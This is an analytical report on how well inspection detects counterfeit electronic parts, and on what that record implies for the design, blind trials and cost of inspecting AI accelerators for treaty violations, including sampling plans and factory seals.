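ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*, by Akhoundov, lists 748 suspect counterfeit or nonconforming parts for 2025, 29% fewer than in 2024. Nonconforming parts are those that fail to meet their specification, whether or not anyone suspects fraud.

ERAI reported 768 parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. The 2024 total of 1,055 was the highest since 2015, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, but the US government reported 248 of those parts in a single batch. Without that batch, the total fell by only 7.4% in 2025. Because one report can change the annual total this much, the total is a poor guide to how many counterfeits are in circulation.

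Chip sales rose by about 26% in 2025, while reports of counterfeit parts fell. Akhoundov suggests that this is partly because high-end AI components, which are harder to counterfeit, accounted for about 35% of the growth. This is plausible for working copies, but a fake made only to deceive an inspector may not have to work, as in the alleged smuggling scheme that used replica servers.

Most reports to ERAI come from those who inspect parts before use. Independent distributors supplied 48% of the reports in 2025 and test laboratories 32%. Equipment manufacturers, who could discover a missed counterfeit when a product fails, supplied less than 1%. ERAI's database therefore has much more information about counterfeits that inspection caught than about those it missed.

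*Procurement Integrity* (Burleigh, Lussier and colleagues, 2010) found that independent distributors sent most of the counterfeits they discovered back for a refund as suspect parts, because investigating further cost too much. The distributors' estimates of how much of their incoming stock was suspect ranged from 0.5% to 35%.

### Would visual inspection have caught every known case?

GAO's 12 purchases and CALCE's blind study both support the claim that visual inspection is a very good test for many counterfeits. People in the industry often go further and say that a thorough visual inspection would have caught every known counterfeit. That stronger claim has no clear published source, and neither GAO's purchases nor CALCE's study covered every known case.

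Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't show that visual inspection catches most counterfeits. Suppose a buyer relies on visual inspection and receives 100 counterfeits. Inspectors catch 60, and the other 40 work well enough that nobody suspects them. Visual inspection would then have caught all of the buyer's known counterfeits, but only 60% of the total.

Hindsight also makes the claim look stronger. If a chip fails in service, an analyst will examine its surface with more suspicion than the inspector who received it, and may find a scratch that now seems obvious. But genuine parts can also look wrong. Burleigh and colleagues show an authentic chip with a 2006 date code on top and a 2002 code underneath, whose printing failed an acetone test. The manufacturer had retested an older chip to a newer specification and remarked it. An inspector strict enough to catch every known counterfeit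 might reject many genuine parts like this one.

I-Connect007 describes a case in which the defense contractor Northrop Grumman discovered suspect memory chips from an approved supplier only after circuit boards had failed. The chips had visible anomalies, but these weren't enough to reject them as counterfeit, because coating the leads with solder before assembly could have caused the same marks. I-Connect007 lists seven kinds of evidence that investigators used, including X-rays, ultrasound, electrical tests and discussions with the manufacturer, and none made a clear case by itself.

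Laboratories could estimate some of what they miss by running two unrelated tests on every part, whatever the first test shows. For example, visual inspection might find 60 counterfeits and radiography 50, with 40 found by both. Visual inspection found 40 of the 50 that radiography found, or 80%, so the 60 it found are probably about 80% of the total. The total would then be about 75. The two tests found 70 between them, so about five were missed by both.

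This method underestimates how many counterfeits are missed if well-made ones tend to pass both tests, as they probably do. Many inspection records also won't contain the data it needs because, according to Zulueta, AS6081 lets distributors stop testing at the first sign of a counterfeit.

### What the record shows about the tests

Many of the parts in ERAI's database failed a visual inspection, a test for remarking or resurfacing, or an electrical test. There seems to be no public breakdown of which test detected each counterfeit first. Visual inspection would probably account for the most first detections, partly because laboratories do it first.

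Most known cases involve recycled or remarked parts. All 12 purchases that GAO had tested showed signs of remarking or reworked leads. According to Burleigh and colleagues, more than half of counterfeits contain the correct die or an equivalent one, as a recycled chip or a relabeled lower-grade chip would. In 2025, 60% of the parts reported to ERAI were obsolete and 36% were still in production. Programmable logic chips were the most common type, at just over 15%.

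Electrical tests have a more ambiguous record. Of the suspect counterfeits reported to ERAI in 2025, 24% had passed electrical tests, 12% had failed them, and the rest had no known result. Akhoundov concludes that almost a quarter would escape a buyer who used only electrical tests. But two-thirds of the parts with a known result had passed, which suggests that the tests miss a much larger share.

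Neither figure is a true miss rate. ERAI classifies a part as nonconforming if the only evidence against it is a failed electrical test, so its list of suspect counterfeits leaves out some that electrical testing may have caught. But companies reporting a part often leave out the tests it passed, which makes electrical testing look better than it is.

Inspection is less effective against well-made counterfeits, such as the two clones with few defects in the study by Richman and colleagues. Richman warns that the standard methods depend heavily on an inspector's experience and judgment and may become less effective as counterfeiters improve. Puschner and colleagues used electron microscopy, which doesn't depend on surface flaws, but still missed some of the changes planted on their densest chip.

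Cohen and Lee conclude that testing works best for simple, low-quality parts and poorly for complex, high-quality ones. They base this mainly on costs and on how rare counterfeits are among high-quality parts. Their conclusion is plausible but still needs to be tested, because they didn't measure detection rates for simple and complex parts separately.

### Accelerators have no base rate

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on the base rate, the share of tested parts that are counterfeit. Cohen and Lee report that the Defense Logistics Agency's testing program found a rate of at least 1.3% in the agency's purchases, and by some measures up to 8.6%. They put the rate for parts from manufacturers and authorized distributors at much less than 0.01%. The table applies the 82% detection rate and 28% false-alarm rate from the 11 laboratories to 10,000 parts.

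| Base rate | Counterfeits flagged | Authentic parts flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 705 | 2,559 | 22% |
| 1.3% | 107 | 2,764 | 4% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 2,800 | 0.03% |

Nobody knows how common altered accelerators are in data centers. Past inspection results would be less useful for estimating this than they are for ordinary parts, because an owner's decision to cheat depends partly on how likely inspectors are to notice. A low rate could rise quickly if inspections became weaker or a forbidden training run became more valuable.

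Inspectors can plan without a base rate if they know how often their tests detect an altered unit, which they can measure in advance. They could then say, for example, that an owner who altered 1% of a site's accelerators would have a 90% chance of being caught.

Detection rates for counterfeit parts are a poor substitute for figures on AI chips. They come mostly from tests on cheap fakes, while a government hiding a training run could practice evading the same tests beforehand. Assuming an 82% detection rate in a sampling plan for accelerators would probably make the inspection look much more effective than it is.

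### A blind trial with altered accelerators

A trial in which one team alters some accelerators and other teams try to find them could supply the missing number. The Defense Logistics Agency tested a method of marking authentic chips with ink that contains plant DNA in a similar way. Metz's *Combating Counterfeiting Program* reports that every marked and unmarked part was correctly identified in the first demonstration. Battelle, a research organization, then tried to defeat the marking more than 400 times without success.

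Battelle's attempts are more useful than the perfect score in the demonstration because they involved an opponent. No successes in 400 attempts would put the chance of success below about 1% for attempts like those, but that isn't evidence about methods Battelle didn't try. A trial with accelerators would have the same limitation, so the team making the alterations should be as skilled as possible, know the inspection procedure in advance, and earn more for each unit that inspectors miss.

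A first trial might use 200 accelerators of the same model.

| Condition | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 140 | To measure false alarms |
| Taken apart or repaired, then reassembled without alteration | 20 | To check whether inspectors are only noticing signs of handling |
| Altered in 20 different ways, two units for each | 40 | To measure detection |

The alterations should include rewritten firmware, hidden flash chips, replaced components and copied identity keys. Making altered processor dies would be too expensive for a first trial, so the organizers could test die inspection separately by changing the reference files, as Puschner and colleagues did.

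An organizer who takes no part in the inspection would give each unit a random code and keep the list of alterations sealed. The inspectors would know that some units might be altered, but not how many or in what way. Several teams would examine the same accelerators in different orders, with the same time and equipment they would have at a real site. They would record a verdict after each test and continue even if they had already found something, so that the organizer could see what each test contributed. Destructive tests would have to wait until every team had finished.

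Suppose one team finds 30 of the 40 altered units. Its measured detection rate is 75%, and if the 40 results are independent, the true rate is probably between 59% and 87%. But each method of alteration was used on two units, and a team that recognizes the method may find both. In the worst case, the two results for each method always match, so the trial has only 20 independent results, and 15 successes out of 20 give a range of 51% to 91%. Adding new methods would therefore be more useful than altering more units by the same methods.

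The trial should produce a separate detection rate for each kind of alteration. Two units per method are too few for that, so a second trial should concentrate on the methods inspectors missed most often. The 160 unaltered units would also give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if a team flagged none of them, the organizers could be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate was below about 1.9%.

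Inspectors who know they are in a trial will probably be more alert than those who have examined hundreds of clean accelerators in a row. A later stage should place altered units in working data centers, with the owners' consent, and include them in routine inspections without telling the inspectors. If both sides held a sealed record of each planted unit, an owner could not later claim that a real violation was part of the trial.

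The organizers should repeat the trial regularly, because staff and methods of attack change. Foster's evidence suggests that feedback would help the teams improve, but each round would need new alterations so that the teams didn't just memorize the old ones. The governments in an agreement could publish the overall detection rate but not the methods that succeeded.

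## What inspection costs, worked through for 10,000 accelerators

Screening one lot of ordinary chips costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. Under the assumptions below, inspecting a site with 10,000 accelerators would cost between $0.6 million and $11 million. Much of that range comes from how many machines stand idle while inspectors examine the sampled ones.

### What laboratories charge

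Few laboratories publish prices, and most of the available figures are old. AERI's *Counterfeit Parts* (2013), a page from a parts distributor, puts the first stage of AS6081 testing, which includes X-rays, X-ray fluorescence and opening the package, at more than $400 per lot. Solvent tests and a close inspection of the outside were usually free, and some customers bought no further testing.

Cohen and Lee collected rough estimates from defense contractors and test laboratories in 2014, and their figures are higher. NTS, a test laboratory, gives a range that depends on whether a visual check finds the problem or the laboratory has to destroy parts to find it.

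| Source | Date | Work on one lot | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERI | June 2013 | First stage of AS6081 tests | $400 or more |
| Cohen and Lee | April 2014 | Simple incoming test under AS5553 | $2,000 |
| Cohen and Lee | April 2014 | AS6081 tests by an outside laboratory | $7,500 |
| NTS | Undated | Screening of fewer than 200 parts | $800–2,000 |

These prices cover different packages of tests, so the table can't show which seller is cheaper. AERI and NTS were also advertising their services. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2014, and laboratory prices have probably risen too.

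The work usually takes days or weeks. Micross, another laboratory, offers standard lead times of less than 10 days in its undated flyer *Counterfeit Mitigation Services*. But in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor (2013) considered the full suite of tests fairly difficult to put into practice because of its time and cost.

### When testing is worth the money

Cohen and Lee worked out when a buyer should pay for testing at all. Let $r$ be the share of lots that are counterfeit and $E$ the cost of letting one through. A buyer who does no testing has an expected cost of $Er$ per lot. A buyer who tests has an expected cost of

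$$T + E\,m\,r + H\,\big[(1-m)\,r + f\,(1-r)\big],$$

where $T$ is the price of the test, $m$ the chance that it misses a counterfeit, $f$ the chance of a false alarm, and $H$ the cost of dealing with a suspect lot.

They set $T$ at $2,000, $H$ at $1,000 and $E$ at $2.7 million, the cost of putting right one counterfeit that had reached military equipment. The error rates came from the comparison described earlier, in which 11 laboratories missed 18% of counterfeits and flagged 28% of authentic parts.

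If 1.3% of lots are counterfeit, as in the Defense Logistics Agency's purchases, testing cuts the expected cost per lot from $35,100 to $8,605. If only 0.01% are counterfeit, testing raises the expected cost from $270 to $2,328. Testing breaks even when about one lot in 970 is counterfeit, or one in 285 if the test costs $7,500.

Cohen and Lee conclude that testing parts is worth the money when the source is risky but not when it is trustworthy. This conclusion depends heavily on $E$. A hidden training run that breaks a treaty could do far more than $2.7 million of harm, so inspecting accelerators could be worthwhile even if violations were very rare.

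### Costs per lot and costs per part

A laboratory has some costs for every lot, such as setting up the instruments and writing the report, and others for every part it examines. Cohen and Lee give 168 parts as the typical lot size in the Defense Logistics Agency's purchases. For a lot of that size, testing at $2,000 to $7,500 per lot adds $12 to $45 to the cost of each part. For a lot of 10 parts, it adds $200 to $750. Splitting an order by date code makes the results more informative, but the buyer pays the lot price for each date code.

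Whether a laboratory runs a test on every part depends largely on the balance between the test's setup cost and its cost per part. Suppose a lot has 168 chips worth $20 each. X-ray inspection costs $300 to set up and $2 per part, while opening the chip packages costs $100 to set up and $150 per part.

| Test | Laboratory's charge | Value of destroyed chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray all 168 | $636 | $0 | $636 |
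| Open three | $550 | $60 | $610 |
| Open all 168 | $25,300 | $3,360 | $28,660 |

X-raying the whole lot costs about as much as opening three chips. For space equipment, the *Counterfeit Parts Prevention Strategies Guide* (Meshel, 2014) recommends X-raying every part and opening three from each date code. For lots of fewer than 10 parts, the guide lets the laboratory use one part instead of three for the destructive surface tests.

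With cheap chips, the laboratory's labor costs much more than the chips it destroys, but with accelerators, the destroyed chips could cost more than the labor. Destroying three accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $90,000, enough to inspect a dozen lots of ordinary chips at the highest price in the first table.

### What the reporting rules cost

The 2012 law also created costs outside the laboratory. Fifty respondents commented on the draft of its main rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2014). One argued that contractors would have to pay for many more repairs that they couldn't bill to the government if the definition of "counterfeit" didn't require intent. The department added "misrepresented" to the definition.

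The rule also lets a contractor treat a part as suspect without testing it, on the reasoning that testing every suspected counterfeit is "not practical or cost effective" (quoted in *DOD Issues Final Rule on Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, from the law firm Wiley).

The later rule requires contractors to search GIDEP, the government's database of bad parts, and report to it. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019) estimates the cost at $14.9 million a year in 2016 dollars, nearly all of it paid by contractors. The agencies expected 5,166 reports a year at six hours each. Their 2014 draft covered far more products and would have required 474,000 reports.

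Industry thought the estimates were too low. The draft allowed three hours per report, but one commenter said a single report could take up to 100 hours, including legal review. At 100 hours each, 5,166 reports would take more than 500,000 hours instead of 31,000. The official cost of $14.6 million must cover much more than writing reports, since it would come to about $470 an hour if spread over 31,000 hours. Most of the money is probably for searching the database.

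GIDEP's participants have reported avoiding more than $2.1 billion in costs since the program began. That total is based on their own estimates and includes savings from problems unrelated to counterfeit chips, such as faulty rivets.

### An inspection in three layers

Now suppose that inspectors visit a site with 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers of eight. They work in three layers:

1. They request a signed report of identity and firmware from every accelerator.
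2. They remove a random sample, photograph and X-ray each unit, read its flash memory and put it back.
3. They take a few units to a laboratory, open them and examine the dies.

The first layer covers every unit because firmware is cheap to check remotely and easy to alter. The U.S. Navy warned in 2017 that targeted attacks were increasingly likely to come through embedded software or firmware. The second layer is meant to detect units that send forged reports, and the third to detect changes to the chip design, which would appear in every unit made from the same masks.

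The costs below are assumptions for illustration, not quotations from suppliers.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one accelerator | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| One hour of an accelerator's use | $2 | $5 |
| One working day of an inspector or technician | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Layer 1: idle time per accelerator | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Layer 1: staff time for the whole site | 20 days | 100 days |
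| Layer 2: bringing equipment to the site | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Layer 2: units sampled | 294 | 460 |
| Layer 2: staff time per sampled unit | Half a day | A day and a half |
| Layer 2: X-ray scan per sampled unit | $300 | $2,000 |
| Layer 2: idle time caused by each sampled unit | 8 accelerators for 12 hours | 100 accelerators for 24 hours |
| Layer 2: chance of breaking a sampled unit | 0.5% | 2% |
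| Layer 3: units opened | 3 | 5 |
| Layer 3: die analysis per opened unit | $20,000 | $400,000 |

The low scan price covers a few flat X-ray images, and the high one covers a coarse three-dimensional scan. The low price for die analysis would cover opening the package, taking infrared photographs and checking the die's markings. The high price would cover about two months on an electron microscope at $200 an hour, plus the analysts' time. Two months is enough to image a few chosen regions of the die, but not all of it.

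The low figure for idle time applies if removing one accelerator stops only its own server. The high figure comes from Baker, who assumed in a very rough calculation that examining one chip would put 100 out of use for a day. This could happen if the accelerators were working together on a job that can't continue without the missing one.

### The chance of finding an altered unit

The sample sizes come from the earlier formulas for lot detection probability. If the owner has altered 100 of the 10,000 accelerators and the test detects every altered unit sampled, inspectors need to sample about 294 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered only 10, inspectors need to sample about 2,590.

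No real test catches every altered unit. If a test catches 65% of the altered units it examines, finding at least one of 100 requires a sample of about 460. The 65% is AS6171's target for moderate-risk parts and is only an illustration here, because the standard's coverage score is an average over many defects and nobody has measured how often inspectors would notice an altered accelerator.

| Units sampled | Test sensitivity | 100 altered | 10 altered | 1 altered |
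|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 | 100% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 294 | 65% | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| 460 | 100% | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| 460 | 65% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 2,590 | 100% | >99% | 95% | 26% |
| 2,590 | 65% | >99% | 84% | 17% |

As in the earlier calculations, these figures assume that the test's misses are independent.

The table covers only the second layer. The first layer would find all 100 altered units if their signed reports were accurate, but none if the owner could forge the reports. Opening three to five units at random would probably miss all 100.

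### The total

| Layer | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and identity check on all 10,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Non-destructive examination of the sample | $386,000 | $8,580,000 |
| Opening a few units | $150,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Total | $561,000 | $11,080,000 |

The low total is about 0.2% of the price of the site's accelerators, and the high total is about 2.2%. Examining one sampled unit costs $1,142 in the low case and $18,000 in the high case, where idle machines account for $12,000.

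The second layer would take 147 working days of staff time in the low case and 690 in the high case. For comparison, Baker cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as saying that checking the inventory of a large civilian nuclear site can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days. That is at most 140 inspector-days, slightly below the low case.

A team of 20 would take about seven weeks in the high case. The owner could meanwhile restore altered units that the inspectors hadn't yet reached, so the inspectors would have to seal or watch the server rooms until they finished. The totals don't include that cost.

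The totals also leave out false alarms. If the examination wrongly flags 1% of genuine units, a sample of 460 produces about five false alarms. Following these up in a laboratory, at $20,000 each, adds roughly $90,000. At the 28% false-alarm rate from the comparison of 11 laboratories, there would be about 129 false alarms, which would cost $2.6 million to follow up.

### Which assumptions matter most

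The next table starts from the low total of $0.56 million and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | From | To | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of altered units the inspection must be able to catch | 100 | 10 | $3.18 million |
| Idle time caused by each sampled unit | 8 accelerators for 12 hours | 100 accelerators for 24 hours | $1.92 million |
| Die analysis per opened unit | $20,000 | $400,000 | $1.70 million |
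| X-ray scan per sampled unit | $300 | $2,000 | $1.06 million |
| Staff time per sampled unit | Half a day | A day and a half | $0.85 million |
| Test sensitivity | 100% | 65% | $0.75 million |
| Price of one accelerator | $30,000 | $50,000 | $0.65 million |

The assumed number of altered units matters most because it determines the sample size. Choosing it is more a political decision than a technical one, since the parties to an agreement have to decide how small a violation they can tolerate. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators, so a site that took part in one would probably have far more than 10 altered units, and inspecting a sample of 2,590 would make little sense.

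Idle time comes second, and better planning could reduce it. In the high case, the 460 sampled units are spread over 100 groups of 100 accelerators. If the inspectors examined all the sampled units in a group on the same day, each group would stop only once. The cost of idle time would fall from $5.5 million to $1.2 million, and the total from $11.1 million to $6.8 million. Inspecting during planned maintenance would save more, but the owner would then know when to expect the inspectors.

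If 10 of the 10,000 accelerators were altered, inspectors would need to sample about 3,980 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, using a test that detects 65% of the altered units it examines. Under the high assumptions, this would cost about $74 million, or $28 million if each group stopped for only one day.

Sites with the same chip could share the cost of die analysis. If one laboratory examined five units on behalf of 10 sites, each site's cost in the high case would fall from $2.25 million to $225,000.

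The price of an accelerator has little effect on the total cost of inspection because inspectors destroy so few. In the low case, the total would stay below $0.9 million even if the price rose to $100,000.

### Sealing accelerators at the factory

An alternative is to control the accelerators from the day they are made. The manufacturer could photograph and X-ray each module, record its serial number and public key, and close the server with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it. The same record would list every later owner, shipment and repair.

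Suppose the images cost $20 to $200 per accelerator and the seals cost $10 to $100 per server. Together they would cost $0.2 million to $2.1 million for the whole site, or about $53,000 to $531,000 per inspection when spread over four yearly inspections. An inspector who needs five minutes per seal could check all 1,250 in 13 working days, for $13,000 to $26,000, without stopping any servers.

Supervising repairs would cost more than checking the seals. If 5% of the accelerators need repair each year, someone has to watch 500 repairs and reseal the servers. At half a day each, this would take one resident inspector all year and cost $250,000 to $500,000. Seals and records would then cost about $0.3 million to $1.1 million a year in total, compared with $0.4 million to $8.6 million for examining a sample of unsealed units once a year.

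One could argue that such controls make sampling redundant, and experience with counterfeit parts partly supports this. Meshel's guide reviewed 487 GIDEP documents on counterfeit parts from 2009 to 2013 and found only two that involved distributors authorized by the manufacturer. Cohen and Lee also doubt that testing can replace a trustworthy supplier. If buyers can avoid most counterfeits by knowing where parts came from, an unbroken record might do the same for accelerators.

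But the controls need checking too. According to Baker, the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, even though seals are meant to save inspectors work. An owner with months of privacy might learn to open a seal without leaving a trace, or to copy one. Records can also be false. Meshel warns that a manufacturer's certificate doesn't guarantee parts are authentic, and recommends asking the manufacturer to confirm the certificate.

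The records also need a starting point. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating AI chips, either at the factory or through declarations and physical inspections, and monitoring them from then on. Accelerators already in data centers have no factory seals, and a seal added today would leave in place any changes the owner had already made, so inspectors would need to sample those units at least once.

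Good records can still make the sample smaller. Meshel's guide recommends electrical tests on every part from an unauthorized seller. If each part has a serial number and its original test data, the guide recommends testing only 10% of the lot, or at least 10 parts. The laboratory can then compare each result with the manufacturer's measurement of the same part.

For sealed accelerators, inspectors might check every seal and take apart 60 units at random. If the owner had found a way past the seals and altered 5% of the accelerators, a perfect examination of those 60 would have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. This approach would cost about $0.4 million to $2.4 million a year, including seals, records and repairs. In the low case that is slightly more than the cost of examining 294 unsealed units, and in the high case it is less than a third of the cost of examining 460. Seals therefore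 save money mainly where taking accelerators out of service is expensive. If the owner had altered only 1% of the accelerators, examining 60 would have just a 45% chance of finding an altered one, so the seals would have to be hard to defeat.
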